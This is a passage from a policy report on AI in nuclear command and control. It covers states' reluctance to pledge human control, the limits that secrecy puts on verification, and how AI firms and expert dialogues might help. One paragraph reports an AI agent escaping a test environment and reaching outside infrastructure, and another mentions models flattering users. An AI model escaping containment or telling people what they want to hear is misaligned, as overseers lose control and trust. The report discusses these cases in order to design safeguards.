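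Cheating matters less when a state would want to keep the promise anyway. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to human control over nuclear decisions without waiting for China or Russia. In the game's terms, they acted like states that put *c* above 1 and saw no benefit in handing the decision to a machine, whatever their rivals did. Less flatteringly, the pledge may have been so loose that it barely constrained them. In either case, the fear of being cheated does not explain why another nuclear-armed state would refuse to make the same pledge.

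### Waiting to see what the technology can do

States are often reluctant to limit their technical capabilities, especially when competition is intense and the technology is new and uncertain, according to the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The chance of an advantage can make waiting worth more than an early agreement. Suppose a joint ban would be worth 1 to a state today, because it would spare both sides some accidents. The technology has a one in five chance of giving the state an advantage worth 4, and if it does not, the state can sign the ban later. Waiting is then worth 1.6 (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1), compared with 1 for signing today, so the state waits even though it thinks the technology will probably give it no advantage.

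This calculation assumes that the advantage will last and that the ban will still be on offer. *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article by the political scientist Justin Key Canfil in *International Studies Quarterly*, examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House cites it when discussing states' wish to stay flexible while a technology is young. Canfil's working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026) traces the delay to secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. But secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead and by how much, so the leader may think its lead is safe and see no reason to accept limits. By the time it discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to an unusually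 far-sighted leader that suspects its lead will be short.

Canfil expresses this argument as a formal model in which states learn about their relative progress as they compete. The evidence is two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and a new dataset of agreements since 1850 that dealt with weapons in advance. States eventually agreed to limits in both areas. A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons from the seabed beyond coastal waters, and a 1977 convention prohibits large-scale manipulation of the environment as a weapon. The convention was not purely anticipatory, because the United States had already seeded clouds over South-East Asia to flood enemy supply routes.

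American experience with missiles that carry several warheads also fits this pattern. The United States led in this technology when it signed the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972, and the agreements did not restrict multiple warheads. Within a few years the Soviet Union had them too, on larger missiles that could carry more of them, and American planners began to worry that their own silos were vulnerable. If a rival catches up in this way, the hoped-for advantage in the sum above might shrink from 4 to, say, 0.5. Waiting would then be worth at most 0.9, and the state would have done better to sign.

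It is less clear how well Canfil's argument applies to AI. Nuclear programmes are among the most secret things a state does, which supports applying it there. But companies and universities publish a great deal about AI, so a government can see roughly how good its rival's engineers are, even if it cannot see what the rival's armed forces have done with their work. By Canfil's logic, a leading state that can see from public research that others are catching up should be more interested in early limits than the leaders in earlier competitions were.

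### Russia and the proposed P5 pledge

Su and colleagues support their argument with a report that Russia was reluctant about a P5 pledge on human control. That report comes from an American statement on 22 July 2024 to a preparatory meeting in Geneva for the NPT Review Conference. Bell, then the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, described the American proposals at a side event three days later.

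The pledge was part of a package that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, proposed in June 2023. He wanted the P5 to set up crisis communication channels between their capitals, notify one another of missile launches, be more open about nuclear policy and budgets, and keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear command and control. American officials also pressed for the pledge separately. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department asked China and Russia to match the Western declarations and said that a statement would be very welcome among the P5. By July the five had reached no consensus on moving ahead with Sullivan's proposals. Bell urged Russia and China to be more constructive but did not say which of them had objected or why.

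Three of the four proposals had little or nothing to do with AI, which weakens the theory that Russia was protecting its plans for AI. If Russia had mainly wanted to keep its options for automation open, it could have accepted the launch notifications and rejected only the pledge on human control, but all four proposals stalled.

The war in Ukraine explains more of Russia's refusal to talk than the hope of an advantage does. In September 2023 the United States suggested ways to replace New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, due to expire in 2026. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that Russia rejected the idea three months later and tied its refusal specifically to American support for Ukraine.

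Russia's account is similar. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), delivered in Geneva on the day Bell spoke, strategic dialogue with the West would remain "pointless" until the United States and NATO gave up their hostile policy. The diplomat complained that American "strategic risk reduction schemes" benefited only the United States, and rejected "compartmentalized" work on transparency and verification. The speech did not mention AI. Alexandra Zubenko, who attended for the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, likewise reported that Russia would not hold a strategic dialogue in isolation from Ukraine. One participant said that some Western delegates, for their part, had orders not to be in the same room as the Russians outside the main debating hall.

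Russia was still taking part in the P5, however. It was chairing the group in the spring of 2024, and Stewart considered it a good sign that the expert meetings were continuing. Russia was evidently willing to meet with the other four members, but not to reach an agreement with the United States.

Russia may also have refused the pledge for a reason connected with automation. The Western pledge of 2022 covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Perimeter system, sensors help determine when a bunker crew receives authority to launch, and Russian officials may not have wanted a text that invited questions about it. General Karakaev's guarded remark about replacing humans would be consistent with that motive. These are inferences, though, and there is much more direct evidence that Russia refused because of the war in Ukraine. That evidence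 still calls for caution, mainly because the war gave Russia a respectable excuse to refuse anything it disliked on other grounds. It would be a better test of Russia's motives if it accepted launch notifications but still refused the pledge.

China had not accepted Sullivan's proposals either, and Arms Control Today's *States-Parties Prepare to Confront Challenges to NPT* says that China had declined further talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks. Four months after the Geneva meeting, President Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use when he met President Biden, so China's reluctance in the P5 probably did not come from a plan to let machines decide. Zubenko thought that China would not discuss its nuclear programme until it had finished modernising or reached parity with the United States. That would be a case of a state putting off talks in the hope of a stronger position,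 but the strength would come mostly from missiles and warheads.

### How quickly can armed forces absorb AI?

Governments can also justify waiting by pointing to the speed of technical change. An agreement signed now might soon cover the wrong systems, or it might bind one state while its rival moves on to something new. Perry World House answers that the pace of AI research matters less than how quickly armed forces can adopt new capabilities. They have to build a capability into their training, doctrine and routines before it gives them an advantage, which takes much longer than inventing it.

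This seems right for nuclear warning and command. A missile force cannot replace its software quickly, because it has to test the new program against the old one, retrain its crews and persuade commanders to rely on the result. A rival would therefore be unlikely to overtake a state that accepted a limit for two or three years. The slow pace would not prevent cheating, though, and Perry World House accepts that states would still find it hard to trust each other's commitments.

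Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) are more worried about speed. They argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can design regulations. Both views can be correct, because a company can release a model to millions of people in a day while an army takes years to trust it with anything important. The difficulty is with military systems that affect nuclear forces from outside, such as software for analysing satellite images or breaking into networks. Armed forces can update these more quickly and have less reason to be careful with them than with a launch system.

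Slow absorption also makes delay look safer. A government that believes its rivals need ten years to field a dangerous system may conclude that it can put off talks for five. Canfil's work suggests that this plan could fail, because the government would have to know how far along its rivals were.

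## How does nuclear secrecy limit what states can discuss?

Nuclear command is one of the hardest areas in which to learn how far a rival has got with military AI, though not everything about it is secret. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public handbook, describes where the main American command centres are, which aircraft would take over if an attack destroyed them, and how officers judge whether an attack is under way. Publishing this probably helps deterrence, since a rival who believes American orders would survive an attack has less reason to attempt one. The Pentagon withholds the details that would help someone defeat the system.

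### What states hide about nuclear command

An attacker who knew how faint a heat source a warning satellite can detect, or which stretch of ocean a radar covers poorly, could plan a strike to avoid detection. Alarm thresholds would be just as useful to an attacker. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. If the Soviet Union had turned that reasoning into a written rule, American planners with a stolen copy would have known how many missiles they could fire before anyone reacted. Procedures reveal how long officers need to reach the leader and who takes over if the leader is dead. An attacker could also use a list of weak points, such as a radio station with no backup, to choose targets.

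Machine learning adds another reason for secrecy. Someone with a copy of a model can privately test it as often as they like until they find inputs that fool it. If the model is used to warn of missile launches, they could search for a way to make it classify a real launch as sunlight reflecting off clouds.

U.S. rules restrict information about nuclear command and control to a small group of people. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) covers a special category of secrets, with its own rules for visitors and for copying and destroying documents. Auditors' findings are also withheld, in whole or in part. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) deals with what would happen after a nuclear attack, but the public can read little more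 than its title because the office has released no redacted version. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published a version of its classified 2019 report on repairs to the nuclear forces, including NC3, but left out whatever the Pentagon considered secret.

The Department of Energy (2026) requires even government employees to have both a security clearance and a need to know before they can see data on nuclear weapons themselves. Pentagon staff must ask the Energy Department for approval to see certain categories of this data, according to the Department of Defense (2020).

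### What this does to the talks

The most obvious effect of secrecy is to keep people silent, either because they don't know about nuclear programmes or because they can't discuss them. Su and colleagues point out that only a privileged few know much about these programmes, even inside their own governments. A diplomat at a meeting about AI may not know whether their country's warning system uses any, and the officer who does know may not be allowed to say. Engineers at AI companies have even less access to this information. Su and colleagues expect that states would need considerable trust before they could discuss even common procedures for handling data, let alone the data itself.

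The NPT adds a legal limit by forbidding the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues argue that this restricts multilateral work on making nuclear systems safer. Audits of the data behind a nuclear AI system would have to stay within one country or, at most, be shared between close partners such as Britain and the United States, which have had a nuclear cooperation agreement since 1958.

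Secrecy also leaves rivals unsure what a promise covers and unable to check whether anyone is keeping it. Governments could settle a promise's meaning with a careful definition, if they were willing to write one, but even then, neither side would know what software the other was running.

### What counts as NC3?

The American meaning of NC3 is much broader than the Chinese one. The Department of Defense's definition includes monitoring the situation and managing the forces, and it counts buildings and even ordinary telephones as parts of the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites some estimates that the American system is made up of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

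Su and colleagues take the narrower Chinese meaning, mainly the software of technical command systems, from a 2024 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute. The institute is part of the US Air Force, so this is an American reading of Chinese usage, not an official Chinese definition.

Suppose the United States and China both promised to keep machine learning out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An American program that searched infrared satellite images for missile launches would break the promise, because the Pentagon lists those satellites among its NC3 equipment. A Chinese program that did the same job might not, if Chinese officials regarded early warning as a separate system that feeds information to the command network. Software for planning nuclear strikes could cause the same dispute, even if both sides acted in good faith.

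Arms treaties often define their scope by listing the items they cover. For nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), such a list would give each side a guide to the other's system, with perhaps 250 entries for the United States alone. States could instead name a function in their promise, such as deciding whether an attack is real, without saying which machines perform it. That would be clearer than the term "NC3" and would reveal little. It would still leave some room for dispute, because states differ in how they authorise nuclear use and in how much of the process they disclose.

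### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to give arms inspectors full access because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side win a war. They use this to explain why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement could leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. If inspectors could see everything, the other side could respond to cheating at once, without having to trust the state being inspected.

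Their formal model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal has to make cheating a bad bet for the state that might arm. Without the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, the condition is

[λ + *t* × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, *G* is the value of success to the cheater, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for good behaviour, which the cheater loses once the other side finds out. *t* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for *G*, 0.4 for *k* and 4 for *S*, monitoring must catch at least 25% of such attempts. If arming gets a little easier and λ rises to 0.3, the minimum doubles to 50%.

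The deal must also be safe for the state being monitored. Above some level of monitoring, the other state would gain more from exploiting what it had learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than from keeping the deal. Suppose that point is reached when *t* is 40%. If λ is 0.2, the two states can agree on any level of monitoring between 25% and 40%. If λ is 0.3, no level satisfies both of them, although each would still prefer a deal to an arms race.

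Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between proof and safety to be worst for things that are small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian goods, especially if they are near other secrets. They remark that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related difficulty that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. An AI model inside a nuclear command centre combines all these problems.

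### The historical evidence

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years.

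Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors to visit factories that could switch from civilian to military production. Britain opposed such visits because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

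During the cold war, talks on a freeze in nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but the first strategic arms talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to see, and in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology.

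The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed only limited inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, it allowed the Americans to use a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, though fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Their account of the INF Treaty shows that this fear can change for political reasons. Soviet leaders accepted inspections largely because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than anything an enemy could use. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from a change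 of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Inspecting an early-warning system

The US Department of Defense describes two checks in its warning procedure that help a commander judge whether an attack is in progress. Operators speak to the sensor sites to confirm what their screens show, and look for two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar.

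Suppose two rivals promise not to use neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, to combine satellite and radar data. The promise would help keep the two sources independent. An inspector would need a great deal of access to confirm that the rivals were keeping it.

| What the inspector would need | Why | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| A map of every computer between the sensors and the commander | The banned model could run on any of them | Targets for missiles and hackers |
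| The source code, and proof that the running program matches it | A neural network can be a small part of a large program | Alarm thresholds and software flaws |
| The numbers a model has learned, and its training data | Some permitted statistical methods look similar | How well the sensors see, and what the state knows about its rival's missiles |
| Trial runs with simulated launches | The program in use may differ from the one on show | Which attacks the system misses, and how long it takes to notice the rest |
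| Logs, manuals and interviews with operators | Staff may consult a separate model | Who decides, how fast, and who can stand in for them |

The inspector could safely drop few of these requests. Someone who had seen the code but not the map would not know what the other computers were doing. The trial runs would be the most dangerous for the host, because any simulated attack that succeeded would show the inspector's government how to carry out a real one.

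A state hosting inspectors would have more to fear if it had only a few weapons. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that combining monitoring with security would be more difficult in South Asia or the Middle East, where nuclear forces are relatively small. A large nuclear power can tell inspectors about one submarine base and still have others, but a small one may have no other forces to rely on.

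Even a complete inspection would soon be out of date. An inspector who has counted missiles in their silos can assume that most will still be there next week, but a technician can replace a program in minutes and restore the old one before the next visit. The two sides could not forbid all software changes, because known flaws need repairs. An officer could also leave the official system untouched, run the banned model on a separate laptop, and read out the result. Su and colleagues suggest that even an inspector who knew a system used AI would struggle to tell how much it had influenced a decision.

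Permanent monitoring might catch a swap, but it would put a rival's equipment inside the warning system, where it could leak data or interfere with the system. The formula also assumes that cheating rarely succeeds within a single period. Fast software changes push λ towards 1. When λ is 1, *t* disappears, so better inspection makes no difference and the state cheats whenever *G* − *k* is greater than *S*. Su and colleagues call the access needed for verification "practically impossible" in nuclear systems, and they are probably right about a promise like this one.

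### Checking without seeing the secret

People who work on nuclear disarmament have faced a similar problem for years, because an inspector must confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, works on such questions. Its members are the European Union and 30 countries, some with nuclear weapons and some without. A common approach is to use an information barrier, a device placed between the inspector and an instrument that measures the radiation from a closed container. The device shows the inspector only a green or red light.

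In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. The host secretly preloads detectors with counts chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring each one to the same total, say 1,000. The inspector then randomly chooses which detectors to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as real. If the object is genuine, every detector reads about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing else. If it is a fake, the readings are uneven. The host cannot adjust the counts to suit a fake without knowing which detectors the inspector will use on it.

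A sealed computer could do something comparable for software. It would examine the warning program, report only whether it contained a neural network, and record a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could check the fingerprint on later visits without seeing the code. Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, just as they have to trust an information barrier. The larger problem is that a matching fingerprint does not show what programs are running on other machines. A green light does not rule out hidden warheads either, but making a warhead requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while copying a program costs almost nothing.

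Research on verifying agreements about AI often concentrates on hardware, because the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, so that inspectors could later check whether its developer had followed agreed rules. This might work for a limit on the most powerful general-purpose models, but a model that merges satellite and radar tracks could be far smaller, and inspectors who watched only big data centres would miss it. Cryptographers can prove that a specific program produced a given result without revealing the program. Such a proof could show that an alarm came from approved software, but it could not show whether the officers had also consulted something else.

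Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the United States reportedly used the UN inspectors as a source of intelligence. Coe and Vaynman also expect better surveillance from outside to help, as satellites helped with monitoring missile silos, but no satellite can see which program a computer is running. A state could hack into its rival's warning system to find out, but if the rival discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it could easily conclude that someone was preparing to disable the system before an attack.

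### Promises that nobody inspects

The formula also covers promises that a state would want to keep anyway. If a successful breach is worth only 3 instead of 10, and the other original values stay the same, the state keeps its promise without monitoring, even if every attempt to cheat would succeed. For example, a government that distrusts neural networks for merging warning data may want to keep a ban on using them for that purpose.

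The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying too much on promises without inspection. It provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme despite having joined, evidently because its leaders thought the weapons were worth having. Such promises are therefore more reliable for uses of AI that armed forces do not much want than for those they expect to bring an advantage.

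A pledge can still restrain the state that makes it, even without inspections. An engineer ordered to install a forbidden model can point to the pledge, and a minister has to consider how a leak would look. Both effects are likely to be stronger in a country with a free press and an inquisitive parliament, so a closed state might restrain itself less than its more open rival does. The United States had a similar worry during the cold war, that its openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union.

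### Can ambiguity deter?

Some secrecy may make war less likely. A rival who does not know how many missiles would set off a nuclear response cannot plan an attack that stays just below that number. For much the same reason, Britain has long declined to say exactly when it would use nuclear weapons. Secrecy can also hide weakness, as it did for Britain between the wars. A state whose warning system often fails would be safer if its enemies did not know about the failures.

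Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found ample evidence against the common belief that Saddam Hussein kept the world unsure about his weapons to deter Iran, and no evidence for it. Whatever Saddam intended, the uncertainty did not protect him from the United States.

States have a stronger case for ambiguity about their launch thresholds and sensors than about the role of machines. A government can declare that only a person may order a nuclear launch and still keep secret how many incoming missiles would trigger one and what its satellites can see. An attacker could infer from this declaration that killing those with launch authority might prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to counter that danger. A state can reduce it by authorizing several people in different places to retaliate, and it can keep their names and locations secret while still promising that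 they will make the decision.

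## What can companies and independent experts contribute?

The engineers who build the leading AI models can explain why a model that passed last month's tests might still fail on an unfamiliar input. But most of them have no access to nuclear command systems and do not know how long a warning officer would have to notice the failure. The officers who run those systems know the procedure, but few have ever built a model, and they may mistake a fluent answer for a reliable one.

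In June 2024, non-government experts from the P5 countries discussed this gap at an online meeting. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), they wanted officials to become more technically literate and AI experts to learn about the legal and political issues. Teaching the officials is much easier, because an officer can take a course on machine learning but an engineer would need a security clearance to take one on launch procedures. Companies are therefore likely to be most useful when they tell armed forces what they know, without needing to learn much in return.

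### What firms can share without secrets

The big AI companies have millions of users, so they see failures that a small classified programme might take years to come across. For example, models tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear. In Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer who studies AI, warned that commanders under pressure might accept an answer because it confirmed what they already believed. An adviser who suspected a nuclear attack could be misled in the same way. A company can test for this without real warning data by asking a model the same question with different slants and seeing whether the answer changes.

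Companies can also share what they learn from security failures. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin discusses an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and reached external infrastructure. Gryazin accepts that this does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command systems, but concludes that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. Armed forces would need several barriers between an AI tool and anything it has no permission to use. A frank account of how the agent escaped would help military engineers design these barriers.

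Testing is harder to share, because a realistic test may need secret data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) partly solved this problem when they built a program to spot conversations about making nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure setting, then wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with the company. NNSA could not release its classified knowledge and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of artificial prompts. It ran them through the program, and NNSA checked the labels.

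The program caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). Harmless conversations are far more common in real life. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a program with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still label all 80 correctly. On real conversations, the program wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East, but a second tool that reviewed several conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

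This program deals with people who might want to build a bomb, not with launching one. But a government could use the same procedure to let a company help test a warning system without seeing the real data. The same weakness would apply, since an artificial test may leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

### What companies and weapons laboratories have announced

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were in fields such as medicine, energy and basic physics. But the company also said it was "critical" to support the laboratories' nuclear security work, which it described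 as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances, but did not say which uses it would refuse.

By August, Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network. NNSA (2025) said that scientists would use it to study, among other things, how plutonium ages, which matters because the United States keeps its warheads for decades without test explosions. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called the partnership an important step in maintaining an American "competitive advantage in AI". According to NNSA, the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, most of which it did not name. Los Alamos also planned another AI machine for basic science in 2026.

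Anthropic says its work with NNSA began in April 2024 and presents it mainly as a check on whether its models could spread dangerous knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a second aim of finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings. The two aims are compatible, since an agency would want to test a model before relying on it.

None of these announcements mentions early warning or the decision to launch. They show that AI companies now work closely with the people who look after American warheads, but not that the companies' models have any part in NC3. They also point to a difficulty for the talks, because the company researchers with clearances are probably the engineers who understand both subjects best, but may not be able to say what they have learned.

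### Selling AI and advising on its limits

A company that supplies a nuclear weapons laboratory has a commercial interest in the rules for military AI. It might favour rules that its products already meet, or strict limits on uses it does not sell products for. In March 2024, Microsoft joined the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in setting up a roundtable on AI, security and ethics. Less than a year later, OpenAI named Microsoft as its partner in the Los Alamos project. That does not show that Microsoft has used the roundtable to protect its business, but the other participants should know about the partnership when they weigh the company's advice.

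Experts and former government evaluators have raised a similar worry about AI safety in general. They say in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the two companies appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols.

*Strange Stability* (2026) reviews a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard. According to Wilson, cold war experts at universities and think tanks gained money and influence by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. He calls the outlook that sustained this research "development without deployment". An AI company could take a similar position today by opposing the use of its models in launch decisions while accepting money to develop them for related tasks. That position might be right, but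 outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had drawn the line for safety or for revenue.

Leaving the companies out would be worse, because nobody else knows as much about how their models fail. It would make more sense for them to give evidence while governments decide what to forbid. The companies could describe failures and propose tests, provided that they disclosed their military contracts and let people with no commercial interest in the results repeat the tests.

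### Using public tests in an agreement

Rival states could use published commercial tests as a shared standard. Perry World House considers these tests easier to cite in an agreement than classified ones. Two states might agree, for example, that any model used to interpret missile warnings must first pass a published test of what it does when one of its sensors fails. Each state would run the test privately and keep the results secret. Experts at a December 2024 roundtable likewise proposed transparent international standards for testing AI in NC3, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025).

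This would mostly settle what counts as careful testing, but neither side would know whether the other had run the test or passed it. Many commercial tests also measure skills such as programming, so someone would have to adapt them for radar tracks. If the test cases were public, engineers could tune a system to pass them without making it more reliable in a crisis, so each government would need secret cases of its own.

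### The P5 experts' dialogue

The longest of the unofficial talks was the Normandy P5 Initiative, run by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It brought together experts from the P5 countries between January 2022 and December 2024. The resulting policy paper, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), mentions four in-person roundtables, several online conferences and consultations with the P5's disarmament ambassadors. The last roundtable included political leaders, military officials, AI specialists and academics. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund the talks and co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral record of what the experts thought.

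The online meeting in June 2024 produced the most candid findings. The experts gave several reasons why the P5 governments were wary of discussing AI in nuclear systems: secrecy, rivalry, doubts about whether the technology was ready, and in some cases a refusal to admit any danger. Su and colleagues also attribute the lack of progress to secrecy and rivalry. The policy paper adds that a state might deny the risks to calm its public while investing heavily in the technology, and that the P5 governments themselves were unclear about how they could bring AI into nuclear command. That uncertainty gives them another reason to avoid negotiating.

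The experts thought a joint P5 declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions should be achievable if governments kept it separate from other disputes. Yet many of them also said that AI in NC3 could not be discussed separately from threats in cyberspace and outer space. Both views may be reasonable, since a short declaration needs less context than a technical discussion. But a month later Russia publicly rejected "compartmentalized" talks, on which the experts' optimism depended.

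The December 2024 roundtable went further. One of its main observations was that armed forces should not use neural networks at all, especially in nuclear systems, because these networks are unpredictable. For rule-based AI that supports decisions, the experts recommended a second source of information for comparison. The policy paper seems to allow some neural networks, since it recommends a second source if "probabilistic AI" is used to detect threats. This is a large difference between documents published two days apart, because machine learning is the part of AI that armed forces are most interested in adopting.

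The Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that participants expressed several conflicting views and that its summary is not a consensus document. The summary does not attribute any view to a country, so readers cannot tell whether the Russian, Chinese and American experts all wanted to ban neural networks, or whether a few academics wanted this and the others did not object.

### Talking about invented crises

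The initiative left out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. In September 2025, SIPRI brought together a wider group of diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, for two days in Stockholm. They worked through three scenarios to judge whether military AI creates new risks of escalation or worsens existing ones. SIPRI did not name the seven states in its announcement, and said the findings would go into a later publication. At a workshop in June, SIPRI had asked participants to consider confidence-building measures and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that states should rule out.

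An invented crisis lets people discuss how a warning system might fail without describing a real one. The Institute for Security and Technology has used imaginary futures for this reason at a workshop where people from government and AI laboratories discussed strategic warning, targeting and decision support while avoiding classified information. Participants can also say what a government in the story should do without appearing to announce their own government's policy. But the organisers choose what happens, and if they write a story in which AI speeds up every decision, the participants will probably conclude that speed is the main danger.

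Some evidence suggests that such meetings influence companies, which can change their research plans without waiting for a treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that after an exercise in July 2025, a senior figure at a leading AI laboratory said it "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". A former defence official told the organisers that ordinary military wargames could not produce such insights because private companies do not routinely take part. The institute had an interest in reporting praise, and did not say which research had changed.

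Other meetings have included more countries but focused less on nuclear risk. The UNIDIR roundtable, which covers AI and security in general, includes experts from China, Russia, the United States and India, as well as states such as Kenya and Ecuador that rarely have a voice on these issues. At its June 2025 session, Michael Karimian of Microsoft argued that companies are well placed to spot risks early in development. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that firms would open up their algorithms, because they protect their core technology. She also noted that the roundtable had trouble finding funding. A Pakistani research centre held a 2025 conference in Islamabad on nuclear deterrence and new technology. Project Ploughshares' *From Stockholm to Islamabad*, written by a participant, describes repeated concern there about shrinking opportunities for dialogue, and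 argues that rivals need a common vocabulary to avoid misreading each other.

### Training officials

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also teaches nuclear specialists about AI. *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a programme that runs from March to December 2026, supported by a $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Participants keep their jobs while they attend monthly seminars, work on policy projects in small groups and spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they meet AI researchers and see how engineers build and test models.

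Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's AI-nuclear policy accelerator are unusually close to real decisions. According to the institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026), some brief generals on nuclear options, evaluate missile crews or build decision-support tools. Of the 26 members, 20 work for the US government, its armed forces, or laboratories and research centres it funds. NATO and the UN employ one each. The institute preferred candidates from the United States and its allies and partners, but hoped to broaden the group later.

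Teaching only one side is still useful, because an officer who has watched a model make a confident mistake may ask better questions before buying one. But the programme cannot show how Chinese or Russian officers think about the same failures. Training could also make officials more enthusiastic about using AI, which would be good only if they had learned where it is reliable.

### The Rome assembly

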